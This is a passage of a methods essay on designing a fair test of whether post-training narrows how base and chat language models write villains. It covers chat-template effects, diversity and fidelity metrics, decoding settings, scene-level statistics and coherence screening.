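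Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested three of the four conditions to study a different question. Maczan asked eight matched pairs of base and chat models about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". The base models gave disclaimers in 12% of answers to plain-text questions. The chat models gave them in 36% of answers to the same plain-text questions and in 53% when the questions were in a chat template. The change in weights accounts for 24 of the 41 percentage points between 12% and 53%, and the template accounts for the other 17.

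The template's share of the effect is still partly a result of post-training, because the chat model learned to respond to the markers during that stage. A writer with access to the weights can leave out the template and may recover what it suppressed, but an effect that remains on plain text is harder to avoid. When an instruction changes the base model's stories, post-training can't be responsible for that change.

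### An interface control on human short stories

*Narrative Flattening*, by Li and colleagues, found that post-training makes the OLMo model's story continuations more uniform. The study ran part of this design as a check. In its main experiment, the base model received only the opening of each story. The chat models received a system message that gave them the role of fiction writers and a user message with instructions to continue the story to its conclusion, at roughly a given length and in the same tone and style.

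For the check, Li and colleagues put the continuation instruction before the opening as plain text, without chat markers, and gave both to the same base model. They did this for stories from *The New Yorker*, *Tell Me a Story* (a collection that recruited writers wrote from prompts) and StoryStar (a free self-publishing site).

The check used three measures. Style variance is how much style differs from story to story, scaled so that the human originals equal 1. Affective charge is the percentage of sentences that a classifier labels as conflict or as surprise and curiosity. Topic unevenness is the standard deviation of the size of topic jumps between neighbouring sentences, divided by the average jump size. It is higher when a story stays on one topic and then moves sharply to another.

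| Measure and stories | Human | Base, raw prefix | Base, plain instruction | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style variance, *New Yorker* | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Style variance, *Tell Me a Story* | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Style variance, StoryStar | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Affective charge, *New Yorker* | 41.0% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 20.7% |
| Affective charge, *Tell Me a Story* | 25.4% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 18.7% |
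| Affective charge, StoryStar | 22.6% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Topic unevenness, *New Yorker* | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| Topic unevenness, *Tell Me a Story* | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| Topic unevenness, StoryStar | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.083 |

Li and colleagues recalculated every value on matched stories for this check, so the base model's style variance on *New Yorker* stories is 3.02 here, about half the figure in their main analysis.

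The *New Yorker* style result shows that comparing a base model on a raw prefix with a chat model can greatly overstate how much variance training removes. Style variance fell by 2.65 between the base model on a raw prefix and the final chat model, but adding the instruction produced 2.32 of that fall without any change to the weights. The instruction barely affected style variance on the other two collections, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The base model may often have stopped following the story when given only a literary opening, and the instruction may have kept it writing one. Its raw continuations of these openings averaged only 12 sentences, compared with 56 in the originals.

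The result for affective charge is more reassuring. On *New Yorker* stories, the instruction accounted for about 10 of the 58 percentage points between the raw base model and the final chat model, and on the other collections it changed the figure by less than two points. The instruction lowered conflict but raised surprise and curiosity, while the later stages of post-training reduced both and increased neutral narration.

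This matters for villains because the conflict label covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. An instruction could make Osric less hostile even without post-training, and a total that also includes surprise would partly hide the change. Researchers comparing the models' villains should therefore report conflict separately.

The prompt can't explain the loss of topic unevenness. The instruction left the base model's unevenness the same or raised it slightly, while the final chat model's unevenness was lower in all three collections.

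Even with this check, the difference between the base model with an instruction and the SFT model combines new weights with a new format, because the base model never received the chat template. Li and colleagues also didn't run the chat weights on a raw prefix, so we can't tell from their results how much variety the chat models would recover without the instruction and template. Every model from SFT onwards received the same format, so format doesn't confound comparisons between those stages. On *New Yorker* stories, style variance fell from 0.52 after SFT to 0.34 after DPO, and affective charge fell from 36.5% to 22.0%.

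### What chat templates do to variety

Peeperkorn and colleagues came close to testing the missing condition. They used 53 premises from the writing forum and five matched pairs of base and chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The base models received the labelled prompt with its 20-token human-written opening. The chat models received the same prompt as plain text and, in a separate run, a version inside their chat template with the instruction "Write a story". Every model wrote 50 continuations for each premise, each from a different human-written opening.

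The chat models' stories were less varied than the base models' even when both received the same plain text. Since the prompt was identical, the difference must come from the weights. Using the chat template reduced variety further, except on a measure of word patterns for Llama 3.1 8B. Both the weights and the template therefore affect how varied the stories are, at least for models of this size.

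The different openings add some variety to every set of 50. This doesn't bias the comparison towards one model, because all three conditions used the same openings, but it means the scores reflect more than within-prompt diversity (the variation among samples from one identical prompt). The template version also added an instruction, so its effect is not due to the markers alone.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) examined the template's effect by keeping the chat weights fixed and changing only the format. They gave five chat models 512 prompts from each of three story collections and drew ten responses to each prompt. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The diversity score for a prompt is the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of responses, where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings and cos measures how closely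 they point in the same direction. A score of 0 means the embeddings all point the same way.

Removing the template raised the score for every model on every story collection. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.42 on the writing forum's premises and from 0.19 to 0.38 on ROCStories, a set of very short everyday stories. In a test with a smaller Llama model, asking for creativity inside the template raised the forum score only from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48.

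The special markers are only part of the cause. Yun and colleagues also replaced them with meaningless substitutes, and then with plain "user" and "assistant" labels. On the tasks they tested this way, both versions gave more variety than the real template but less than the bare instruction. A conversational layout alone seems to bring back some of the chat model's behavior, so a prompt that drops the markers but keeps the role labels is not a fair substitute for a raw story prefix.

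Yun and colleagues also trained a small Llama base model on instruction data, once with a chat template and once without. On the forum premises, the model trained without the template scored 0.53, and the template-trained model scored 0.55 when prompted without its template. Yun and colleagues describe these two set-ups as about equal in diversity. On ROCStories, though, the model trained without the template scored 0.40, which is closer to the template-trained model's score with its template (0.36) than without it (0.47). Training on instructions may narrow short stories in whatever format the model learns, in which case removing the template from training would not solve the whole problem.

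These scores don't show whether the more varied stories were good. Yun and colleagues checked quality on general questions, where an automatic judge preferred the answers written with the template. Without the template, a chat model might write a wider range of stories or produce text that isn't a story, and either would raise an embedding score.

The same pattern appears in a much smaller writing task. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver when the models used chat templates, but without the templates, the models also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

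Changing the format doesn't always restore variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested Olmo models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppressed the reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. On the forum premises, post-training had lowered an embedding-based diversity score from 0.54 to 0.20, and suppressing the reasoning raised it by only 0.046. The paper concludes that the loss is in the weights. The test kept the rest of the chat format, so it doesn't contradict the gains from removing a template, but it makes a full recovery through prompting look less likely.

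### Choosing a framing for a villain test

For a first test, a researcher could give both models a raw prefix of a few paragraphs, because it adds the least text beyond the story itself. Both models would then get the same prefix with a plain instruction before it. The chat model would also get the instruction inside its chat template, since most people use it that way.

The researcher should compare framings on stories that are not part of the test, and judge each one by how many of its continuations are stories at all. Choosing the framing that gives the base model the most convincing villains, while leaving the chat model with its standard prompt, would create a gap even between two equally capable models. If the researcher does search for the best villain prompt, they should search equally hard for both models.

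To check whether the title affects the result, the researcher could run Osric's opening under two titles with different moral slants, such as "The King's Bridge" and "The King's Repentance". If the chat model writes fewer schemers than the base model under both titles, the choice of title doesn't explain the difference. If the difference appears under only one, that title has affected one of the models, and the researcher needs to try more framings before attributing a general loss to post-training.

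## Building the prompt set and sampling the stories

To compare how two models portray villains, a researcher needs story openings whose characters differ morally but in little else. The villain benchmark by Yi and colleagues sorts characters from novels into four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists who put their own interests first, and villains who set out to harm others. It has 200 characters at each level, spread over 325 scenes.

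However, the scenes change along with the characters. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, paces his office and wonders whether to save an innocent man by confessing. The cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon faces a hostile crowd in the street. If a model writes Joffrey less well, the reason may be his cruelty or that riots are harder to write than a man thinking in his office.

### One scene with four motives

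A fairer comparison keeps the scene and rewrites only the motive. Jun and colleagues did this with character profiles, in one test changing only a character's goal or moral outlook and leaving every other field as it was. A story opening can work the same way. In this invented one, Nora Pell helps her brother run a boatyard:

> Nora Pell had kept her brother's accounts since his stroke. On Thursday she laid the bank's form beside his breakfast and uncapped the pen for him.

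One more sentence then sets the moral level:

| Level | Final sentence of the opening |
|---|---|
| Paragon | She had sold her own house to pay his debts, and his signature would keep the yard in his name. |
| Flawed but good | She had lost some of his savings on a bad loan, and his signature would hide it until she repaid him. |
| Egoist | She had wanted the yard since their father died, and his signature would put it in her name by Friday. |
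| Villain | She had waited years to see him beg, and his signature would put him out of the yard by Friday. |

Each sentence has 20 or 21 words and involves the same signature, so length and detail can't explain much of any difference between levels. A few readers should sort the openings into levels without seeing the labels. When Jun and colleagues checked 40 of their profiles this way, the majority view of three people matched the automatic moral or immoral label for 90% of them.

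The paragon has nothing to hide from her brother, but the other three Noras do. A model might therefore do worse on the villain because deception is hard to write, whatever the motive. It is worth adding a kind liar to some scenes, such as a Nora who has secretly paid her brother's debts and never wants him to find out. If the chat model writes her well and the villain badly, a general weakness at writing deception is unlikely to be the cause.

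### Invented and well-known characters

A famous villain may appear in a model's training text, and the model may even recite the book. A base model that recites a novelist's villain would look like a very good writer of villains. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested for memorisation by giving models passages of 25 to 800 tokens from books and measuring how likely they were to produce the next 50 tokens word for word. Longer passages brought out more memorised text, though the amount varied by book and model, and some books seemed hardly memorised at all.

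Invented characters such as Nora avoid most of this problem and suit the main test. The motives of famous characters are also harder to rewrite, because a kind Joffrey contradicts what the model has learned about him. Famous characters work better in a smaller, separate set where each keeps their morality from the original book. The researcher can search those continuations and set aside any with long word-for-word matches to the book.

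If a model does much better on the famous set, it may be relying on what it learned about the books in training. Jun and colleagues found only small differences between well-known and invented characters, but their profiles were about 600 words long, and they caution that the result may not hold for less detailed ones. A story opening usually gives much less detail about a character.

### Where the opening should stop

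The opening should end before the act that settles what the character is like. In Nora's story, that act comes when her brother is about to sign the form. She might explain it to him, or talk about the weather while he signs. If the opening already includes her lie, it leaves little of her character for the model to fill in.

If the opening ends with the uncapped pen, before any motive appears, the continuation has to establish what sort of woman Nora is, and 20 continuations show which Noras the model writes by default. With the motive included, they show whether the model follows through on a character it has been given. Running both versions takes little extra work because the version without a motive is the same for all four levels.

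Li and colleagues cut each human story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and the position of the cut changed how the models compared. The table gives their results for *New Yorker* stories at the 40% and 90% cuts. It uses two measures from their instruction check, topic unevenness and affective charge (the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity).

| Measure | Story shown | Human | Base model | Final chat model |
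|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective charge | 40% | 42.0% | 70.7% | 21.1% |
| Affective charge | 90% | 39.5% | 84.9% | 19.5% |
| Topic unevenness | 40% | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.083 |
| Topic unevenness | 90% | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.078 |

The two models' gap in affective charge grew from about 50 points to 65, while their gap in topic unevenness disappeared. A researcher who used only the last cut would have concluded that post-training did not affect topic unevenness. The late continuations are also shorter, which makes both measures noisier.

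A cut made at a fixed percentage of each story can come before or after the decisive act. For a villain test, it is better to read each story and choose the cut by hand.

### The human continuation as a third arm

When an opening comes from a finished story, researchers can compare the two models' continuations with the author's own. Li and colleagues held back the rest of each story for this purpose. If readers score the human text without knowing its source, their scores also show how strict they are. A model whose villains convince readers half the time looks weak if the published villains convince them 95% of the time, but fairly good if the figure is 60%.

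The author wrote only one ending, so this arm can't show how much human continuations of the same opening would differ. It also covers only the motive the author chose. Nora's scene has no original, but the researcher could pay several writers to continue each version, which would solve both problems.

Published stories bring back the risk of recitation. Stories that appeared after the developer collected the base model's training data are the safest source.

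### A design with 4,800 stories

Suppose the researcher writes 15 scenes like Nora's, each with four motives, for a total of 60 openings. The two-by-two design described earlier has four combinations of weights and framing. Sampling 20 continuations of every opening under each combination gives 60 × 4 × 20 = 4,800 stories.

| Choice | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| 4 moral levels | Telling a general weakness at character from one that begins with selfishness or with cruelty |
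| 15 scenes | Checking that the result doesn't depend on boatyards and breakfasts |
| 4 combinations of weights and framing | Separating the effect of post-training from that of the instruction |
| 20 samples | Estimating how often a model writes a given kind of Nora, and how much its versions differ |

Twenty samples can still miss something rare. If a model writes a convincing villain 5% of the time, 20 samples will include at least one only 64% of the time. If none appears, the true rate for that opening could still be as high as about 14%.

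At 600 words a story, the set runs to almost 2.9 million words, which would take one person roughly 190 hours to read. Most researchers would have to read only a random sample or use an automatic judge for the stories they don't read.

### Why scenes count and samples don't

Each model writes 300 villain stories from each framing, but the stories are not independent. Twenty continuations of Nora's breakfast, for example, share a setting, a relationship and a plot that may happen to suit one model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the samples for each question first, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. Here each scene is treated as a question.

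Miller also gives a formula for what extra samples are worth. The variance of the overall average is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where n is the number of scenes and K the number of samples per scene. Var(x) measures how much the true rate differs from scene to scene, and E[σ²] is the average random variation between samples of the same scene. More samples shrink only the second term.

Suppose the true rate of convincing villains varies evenly between 0 and 100% across scenes, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. Suppose also that the base and chat models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, because some scenes suit both. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

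| Scenes | Samples per scene | Error in one model's rate | Error in the base–chat difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 15 | 200 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Generating ten times as many stories from the same 15 scenes barely reduces the errors. Writing 60 scenes and taking five samples from each keeps the total at 4,800 stories and cuts the errors by about 40%. A researcher who wrongly treated one model's 300 stories from the 15 scenes as independent would report an error of 2.9 points for its rate instead of 7.8.

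The figures in the last column apply when the researcher subtracts one model's rate from the other's within each scene. Without this pairing, the error for 15 scenes would rise from 8.2 to 11.1 points.

The four versions of Nora's scene don't count as four scenes either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly groups paraphrases of a question with the original, which reduced 195 prompts in one test to 75 units. To estimate uncertainty by repeated resampling, the researcher should draw whole scenes with all their stories, a method the software library *evalci* (2026) provides.

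For the question about villains, each scene can supply a single number, which gives the whole study 15 numbers to analyze. Suppose the chat model writes 18 convincing paragons and 6 convincing villains out of 20 each, while the base model writes 12 and 9. The moral gap (villains minus paragons) is −12 for the chat model and −3 for the base model, so this scene contributes a difference of −9.

Fifteen is a small number for the usual statistical tests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the standard minimum for one common method. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

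A permutation test is a reasonable alternative for 15 scenes. If post-training had no effect on the moral gap, each scene's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher can calculate the average difference under all 32,768 combinations of signs and count how often it is at least as extreme as the observed average.

Taking 20 samples per prompt shows how much a model's stories vary within that prompt. Twenty stories give 190 pairs to compare, while five give only 10. A study of how many different villains a model can make from the same opening therefore needs more samples, while a study of the average gap between the models should favour more scenes.

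### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Decoding settings control how software draws each token from the model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.

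The same settings can suit one model and ruin the other's text. Suppose only one word fits at some point in Nora's story, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the remaining probability equally. The base model gives the right word 90% and the chat model gives it 99%. The chance of drawing an unsuitable word is then:

| Settings | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
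| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 5% | 0% |
| Temperature 1.2, top-p 0.95 | 30% | 1.5% |

The example exaggerates the danger, because real text often allows several good words, but base models do spread their probability more widely than chat models. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, which they call the branching factor. It was typically two to five times as high in base models as in their chat versions.

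They also tested how sampling settings affect scores on science and mathematics questions. Moving from temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 to temperature 1.0 with no top-p limit cut the Llama 3 70B base model's score from 78.0 to 63.5 and the chat version's from 78.5 to 75.9. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the base model lost 31% of its score and the chat model 20%. These questions don't test storytelling, but a base model that loses track of a calculation at high temperature may well also lose track of story details, such as what Nora's brother knows.

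Ai2's sample code uses different sampling settings for its base and chat models. The base model's code, on the model card for *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, uses a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. The chat model's code, in *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, uses a top-p of 0.95 and limits each choice to the 50 most likely tokens.

### Length and stopping

Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2 and top-p of 0.95 for every Olmo model. Their continuations came out at very different lengths:

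| Stories | Writer | Words | Sentences | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | Human | 875 | 56 | 16 |
| *New Yorker* | Base model | 498 | 12 | 41 |
| *New Yorker* | Final chat model | 642 | 43 | 15 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | Human | 474 | 41 | 12 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | Base model | 477 | 16 | 29 |
| *Tell Me a Story* | Final chat model | 448 | 35 | 13 |
| StoryStar | Human | 848 | 72 | 12 |
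| StoryStar | Base model | 757 | 34 | 23 |
| StoryStar | Final chat model | 609 | 43 | 14 |

The last column is the average number of words divided by the average number of sentences. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations come to about 41 words a sentence, so they may well contain a lot of degraded text. This is an inference from the averages, and Li and colleagues don't report it. Their software started a new sentence only where a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark was followed by a space and then a capital letter, quotation mark or opening bracket, so it would count a rambling list or a page without capitals as one sentence. Long literary sentences could also raise the average, but the human writers of the same stories averaged 16 words a sentence.

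If the text was degraded, some of the base model's apparent range may be noise, because a classifier could easily mistake garbled, hostile text for a vivid villain. The excess conflict described earlier appears only in the base model's *New Yorker* continuations, where the text looks most suspect. In the other two collections, where its sentences were shorter, 12% and 10% of them expressed conflict, almost the same as in the human originals.

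Length alone also changed the size of one result. When Li and colleagues estimated style from eight sentences per continuation, the base model's variance from story to story fell from 6.0 to 2.5 times the human level, and the final chat model's fell from 0.52 to 0.29 times. The base model still varied far more.

Only the chat models received a target length. Generation ended when the model produced its end-of-text token or reached a limit of about 1.5 tokens for every word in the human ending, up to 2,048 tokens. Without a target length, a base model can continue past the end of Nora's story or be cut off in the middle of her lie.

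A researcher can reduce these problems by giving both models the same generous limit and recording why each continuation stopped. A row of asterisks may mark a change of scene, so stopping there automatically could cut a story short. A safer method is to generate the full text and then remove anything after the story ends, using the same rule for every model. For measures that depend on length, the researcher can compare the first 300 words of each story, but should read the whole story to see whether Nora gets her signature.

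### A trial run

Before generating the 4,800 stories, the researcher should try several temperatures on scenes that are not part of the test. With five such scenes, five temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2, the four combinations of weights and framing, and 10 samples of each, this would take 1,000 stories. Readers would check only whether each text is still a story, its sentences make sense, and its characters keep their names and remember what has happened. As with the choice of framing, they should not judge the villains yet.

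The main run could then use the highest temperature at which, say, 90% of each model's stories pass. If the models need very different temperatures, the researcher can repeat part of the main run with each model at its own best setting. If a shortage of convincing villains appears only at the shared temperature, it may come from the decoding.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it changes the model's behaviour. For example, a model that answers "true" to a true-or-false question 60% of the time at temperature 1 answers "true" every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature could likewise make a model that sometimes writes a scheming Nora seem never to write one.

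## Measuring range without rewarding incoherence

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that random text is as diverse as text can be, but useless. Base models write garbled stories more often than chat models do. A measure that counts every garbled Nora Pell as a new version of the character would therefore make post-training appear to destroy range that the base model never had.

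### Diversity and fidelity

A researcher needs to measure across-story diversity and character fidelity as well as within-prompt diversity, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Across-story diversity is how much a model's continuations differ from one opening to another. Character fidelity is how well a portrayal matches the traits and motives in the opening.

A model could write Nora as a cold schemer in all twenty of her continuations, King Osric as a jovial sadist in all of his, and Mrs Aldous as a patient flatterer in all of hers. Its within-prompt diversity would be close to zero, but its across-story diversity would be high. Another model could write Nora as twenty different types of character, then use the same twenty types for Osric and Mrs Aldous. Its within-prompt diversity would be high, but its across-story diversity would be low because the opening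 hardly affects what it writes.

Suppose the opening establishes that Nora has waited years to see her brother beg. If a model makes her a penitent in one sample, a spy in the next and a ghost in a third, its output is diverse but has almost no fidelity. Fidelity is high but diversity is absent when a model convincingly writes the same vengeful Nora twenty times.

The openings without a motive therefore suit the diversity measures, and those with a motive suit fidelity scoring.

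### Counting effective motives

The most direct way to measure a range of characters is to label them and count the labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) labels attributes such as location in stories that begin "Once upon a time" and measures how widely the labels spread. For villains, readers who don't know which model wrote each story could label the villain's motive.

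A plain count of motives gives one that appears once the same weight as one that appears eight times. Shannon entropy takes the frequencies into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of stories with motive i. Taking exp(H) turns the entropy into an effective number of motives. A model that uses five motives equally often scores 5, and a model that uses five but strongly prefers one scores much lower.

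In this invented example, each model continues the boatyard opening ten times, with no motive given. Four of the base model's stories are incoherent. In one, the brother's name changes twice, and another breaks off into an advertisement for outboard motors.

| Nora's motive | Base, all stories | Base, coherent stories | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the yard for herself | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Revenge for an old humiliation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
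| Hiding money she has lost | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fear of ending up poor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pressure from a lover | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoys his dependence on her | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes she is protecting him | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Number of stories | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Effective motives, exp(H) | 5.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

For the chat model, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64, and exp(0.64) is 1.9.

The base model's 3.8 comes from only six stories, which can't contain more than six motives. Comparing it with a figure from ten stories would be unfair, so the researcher should calculate the chat model's figure from six stories too. The average over all 210 ways of choosing six of its ten stories is 1.8. The base model therefore has about twice the chat model's range, down from nearly three times before the screening.

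Most of the base model's fall from 5.5 to 3.8 comes from having fewer stories. Random sets of six from its original ten stories would average 4.2. The remaining drop, from 4.2 to 3.8, comes from losing the variety that the garbled stories had added.

Comparing equal numbers of coherent stories is a good way to find out what a model can write. A novelist who pays for ten attempts from each model would care more about the comparison of 3.8 with 1.9, because she pays for the unusable stories too.

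The result also depends on how finely the readers divide the motives. If they merged "wants the yard" with "fear of ending up poor", the base model's first figure would fall from 5.5 to 4.4 and the chat model's would stay at 1.9. The researcher should finalize the list of motives, including a label for stories that show no motive, before anyone reads the test stories.

#### Measures that depend less on the number of samples

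Shypula and colleagues encountered the sample-size problem when they calculated the share of outputs that were unique. A model with a limited stock of ideas gets a lower share the more it writes, so this measure can't fairly compare models with different numbers of usable outputs.

The share of pairs that differ has no such tendency and settles at 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two random stories have different motives. For Nora, 40 of the base model's 45 pairs differ, or 89%. The share is 87% among the base model's six coherent stories and 38% for the chat model. This measure is a useful check on exp(H), though it is less sensitive to rare motives.

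*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses the Vendi Score, a measure related to exp(H) that uses the similarity between each pair of outputs instead of labels. The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and n when n outputs have nothing in common. If every similarity were either 0 or 1, it would equal exp(H). With story embeddings, though, a change of setting can raise the score as much as a change of motive, so it can't replace the readers' labels.

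### Measuring style and topic

Li and colleagues measure style by turning each sentence into an embedding, using a model trained to represent style independently of content. The average of a continuation's sentence embeddings gives one point, z̄, for the whole continuation. Style variance is then

V = tr(Cov(z̄₁, …, z̄ₙ))

The covariance matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal, and the trace, tr, adds these up. V is therefore the total variance of the points, before scaling to the human level.

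This formula can measure either kind of diversity. Within-prompt diversity is V calculated over the samples from each opening, then averaged over all openings. Across-story diversity is V calculated over the averages of each opening's samples. The main figure that Li and colleagues report pools all continuations, so it includes both kinds.

A single wild story can dominate V, because variance depends on squared distances. Five stories whose styles lie along a line at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a variance of 20. Five stories spread evenly at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 have a variance of only 15.6, though most people would call them more varied. The average distance between two stories reverses the ranking, at 4 for the first set and 5 for the second. Reporting both measures helps show whether a few outliers explain a base model's apparent range.

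V doesn't show whether the model's style resembles human style. For that, Li and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(m, m′) − 2 × average k(h, m)

Here h and h′ are different human sentences, m and m′ are different model sentences, and k is a similarity score that is close to 1 when two sentences have nearly the same style and falls towards 0 as their styles diverge. If the human and model sentences have the same spread of styles, the three averages match and the result is about 0.

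A low MMD can be misleading. In an invented example, human sentences have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. A sprawling model's sentences average 0.35 with one another and 0.3 with the human ones, so its MMD is 0.5 + 0.35 − 0.6 = 0.25. A narrow model's sentences average 0.8 with one another and 0.4 with the human ones, so its MMD is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.5. The sprawling model gets the better score even though its typical sentence is less like a human one. The published figures for *New Yorker* stories are similar, at 0.25 for the Olmo base model and 0.52 for the final chat model, and Li and colleagues attribute the base model's low figure to its sprawl.

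They also set how quickly k falls with distance, and do so separately for each comparison. A researcher comparing several checkpoints could instead use one setting throughout, to measure them all on the same scale.

The third measure, topic unevenness, is calculated within a single story as sd(d) / mean(d), where sd is the standard deviation and d are the distances ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖ between the topic embeddings of neighbouring sentences. The final Olmo chat model's distances were slightly larger on average than those of human writers (1.167 against 1.133), but their standard deviation was smaller (0.095 against 0.117), so the chat model changed topic in steps of more equal size.

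Incoherence can lower this measure. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the human *New Yorker* continuations, the unevenness of those continuations fell from 0.104 to about 0.081, which is also the final chat model's score on its unshuffled text. A low score can therefore mean that a story is either flat or jumbled, and someone has to read it to find out which.

None of these three measures can detect a character. A model could give the same remorseful thief a dozen prose styles and score very well on V. Automatic measures also don't track what readers value. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared seven common text measures with human ratings of 200 short stories, and most correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get slightly lower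 creativity ratings.

### Why short continuations look more varied

A continuation's average style is an estimate, and an estimate from a few sentences is noisy. Let B be the true variance between continuations and W the variance between the sentences within one. If the sentences vary independently and each continuation has n of them, then

V ≈ B + W/n

Two models with the same true variety can therefore get very different scores. With B = 1 and W = 20, a model that writes 50 sentences at a time scores 1.4, and one that writes 6 at a time scores 4.3.

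The *New Yorker* comparison had much the same imbalance. In the length check by Li and colleagues, human continuations had about 55 sentences each, while base-model continuations had only about 6. The noise from such short continuations helps explain why using eight sentences from every continuation cut the base model's style variance from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level.

The lower figure is an imperfect estimate of the true ratio, because using eight sentences also adds noise to the human side. Many of the base model's continuations must also have been too short to supply eight different sentences. The check doesn't correct for garbling either, since eight garbled sentences can still look like a bold new style.

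Measuring only the first 300 words of each story avoids the imbalance in a villain test. The researcher should also report how many continuations were too short to include, since dropping them could favour one model.

### Screening for coherence

The screen can use the same criteria as the trial run, so it rejects incoherent stories, even beautifully written ones, but keeps stories that are merely dull. Readers should apply the screen without knowing which model wrote each story, and the researcher should report each model's pass rate next to its diversity.

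*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* shows how to report the effect of such a screen. On tasks with checkable answers, it calculates diversity over all outputs (Dₐ) and again over only the correct ones (D꜀). The difference, Dₐ − D꜀, is the variety that came from errors. Doing the same calculation with coherent stories instead of correct answers would show how much of a base model's variety comes from incoherent stories.

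Shypula and colleagues used a quality score instead of a pass or fail. For each pair of stories they calculated

V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

where V₁ and V₂ are quality scores between 0 and 1. A language model supplied both the quality and the similarity scores. The weighting can reverse a ranking. Out of 100, the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 70 for unweighted diversity, far above the 25 of the Tulu 3 chat model trained from it. After weighting, the base model scored 10 and the chat model 19.

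Much of that reversal comes from the quality scores, which averaged 0.32 for the base model and 0.91 for the chat model. Multiplying the scores of two average stories gives about 0.10 for the base model and 0.83 for the chat model, an eightfold advantage before any difference between the stories is counted. The weighted figure is a reasonable measure of how much good and varied writing a model produces. It is less suitable for finding out what post-training removed, because a general improvement in polish can hide a loss of villains.

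In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) tested three stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo chat model but omitted its base model because it wrote incoherent stories and exceeded the word limit. The omission was reasonable, but without that baseline their results can't show what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed. Giving the base model a human-written opening to continue and then screening its stories might have kept it in the study.

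Their way of comparing stories would work well for villains. A reader sees one story and two others written from the same prompt, and chooses which of the two is closer to the first. Two people who independently judged 100 such sets agreed on 86% of them. For Nora, the first story and one of the other two could come from the chat model, and the remaining one from the base model. If readers nearly always match the two chat stories, the chat model's Noras resemble one another more than they resemble the base model's. The base story must have passed the screen, because readers could otherwise match the chat stories only because the base story is garbled.

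Screening out incoherent stories can also remove real character range. A reader may mistake a narrator's lies for continuity errors, or reject a murderer's broken monologue as nonsense. A second reader should check the rejected stories, and the researcher should report the results with and without screening.

### Scoring fidelity

Yi and colleagues score a character by deducting points for lapses. A language model acts as the rater. It lists each place where the character acts, speaks or thinks inconsistently with the assigned traits, and gives each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

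S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction, and T is the number of dialogue turns the character speaks.

The scene between Maeve and Erawan shows what this means in practice. Claude Opus 4.1's Maeve lost 5 points for cheaply giving away where a key was and 3 for snarling, so D is 8 and Dₘ is 5. GLM-4.6's Maeve lost 4 points for a reckless provocation, so D and Dₘ are both 4. If each Maeve spoke five times, an invented number, the scores would be:

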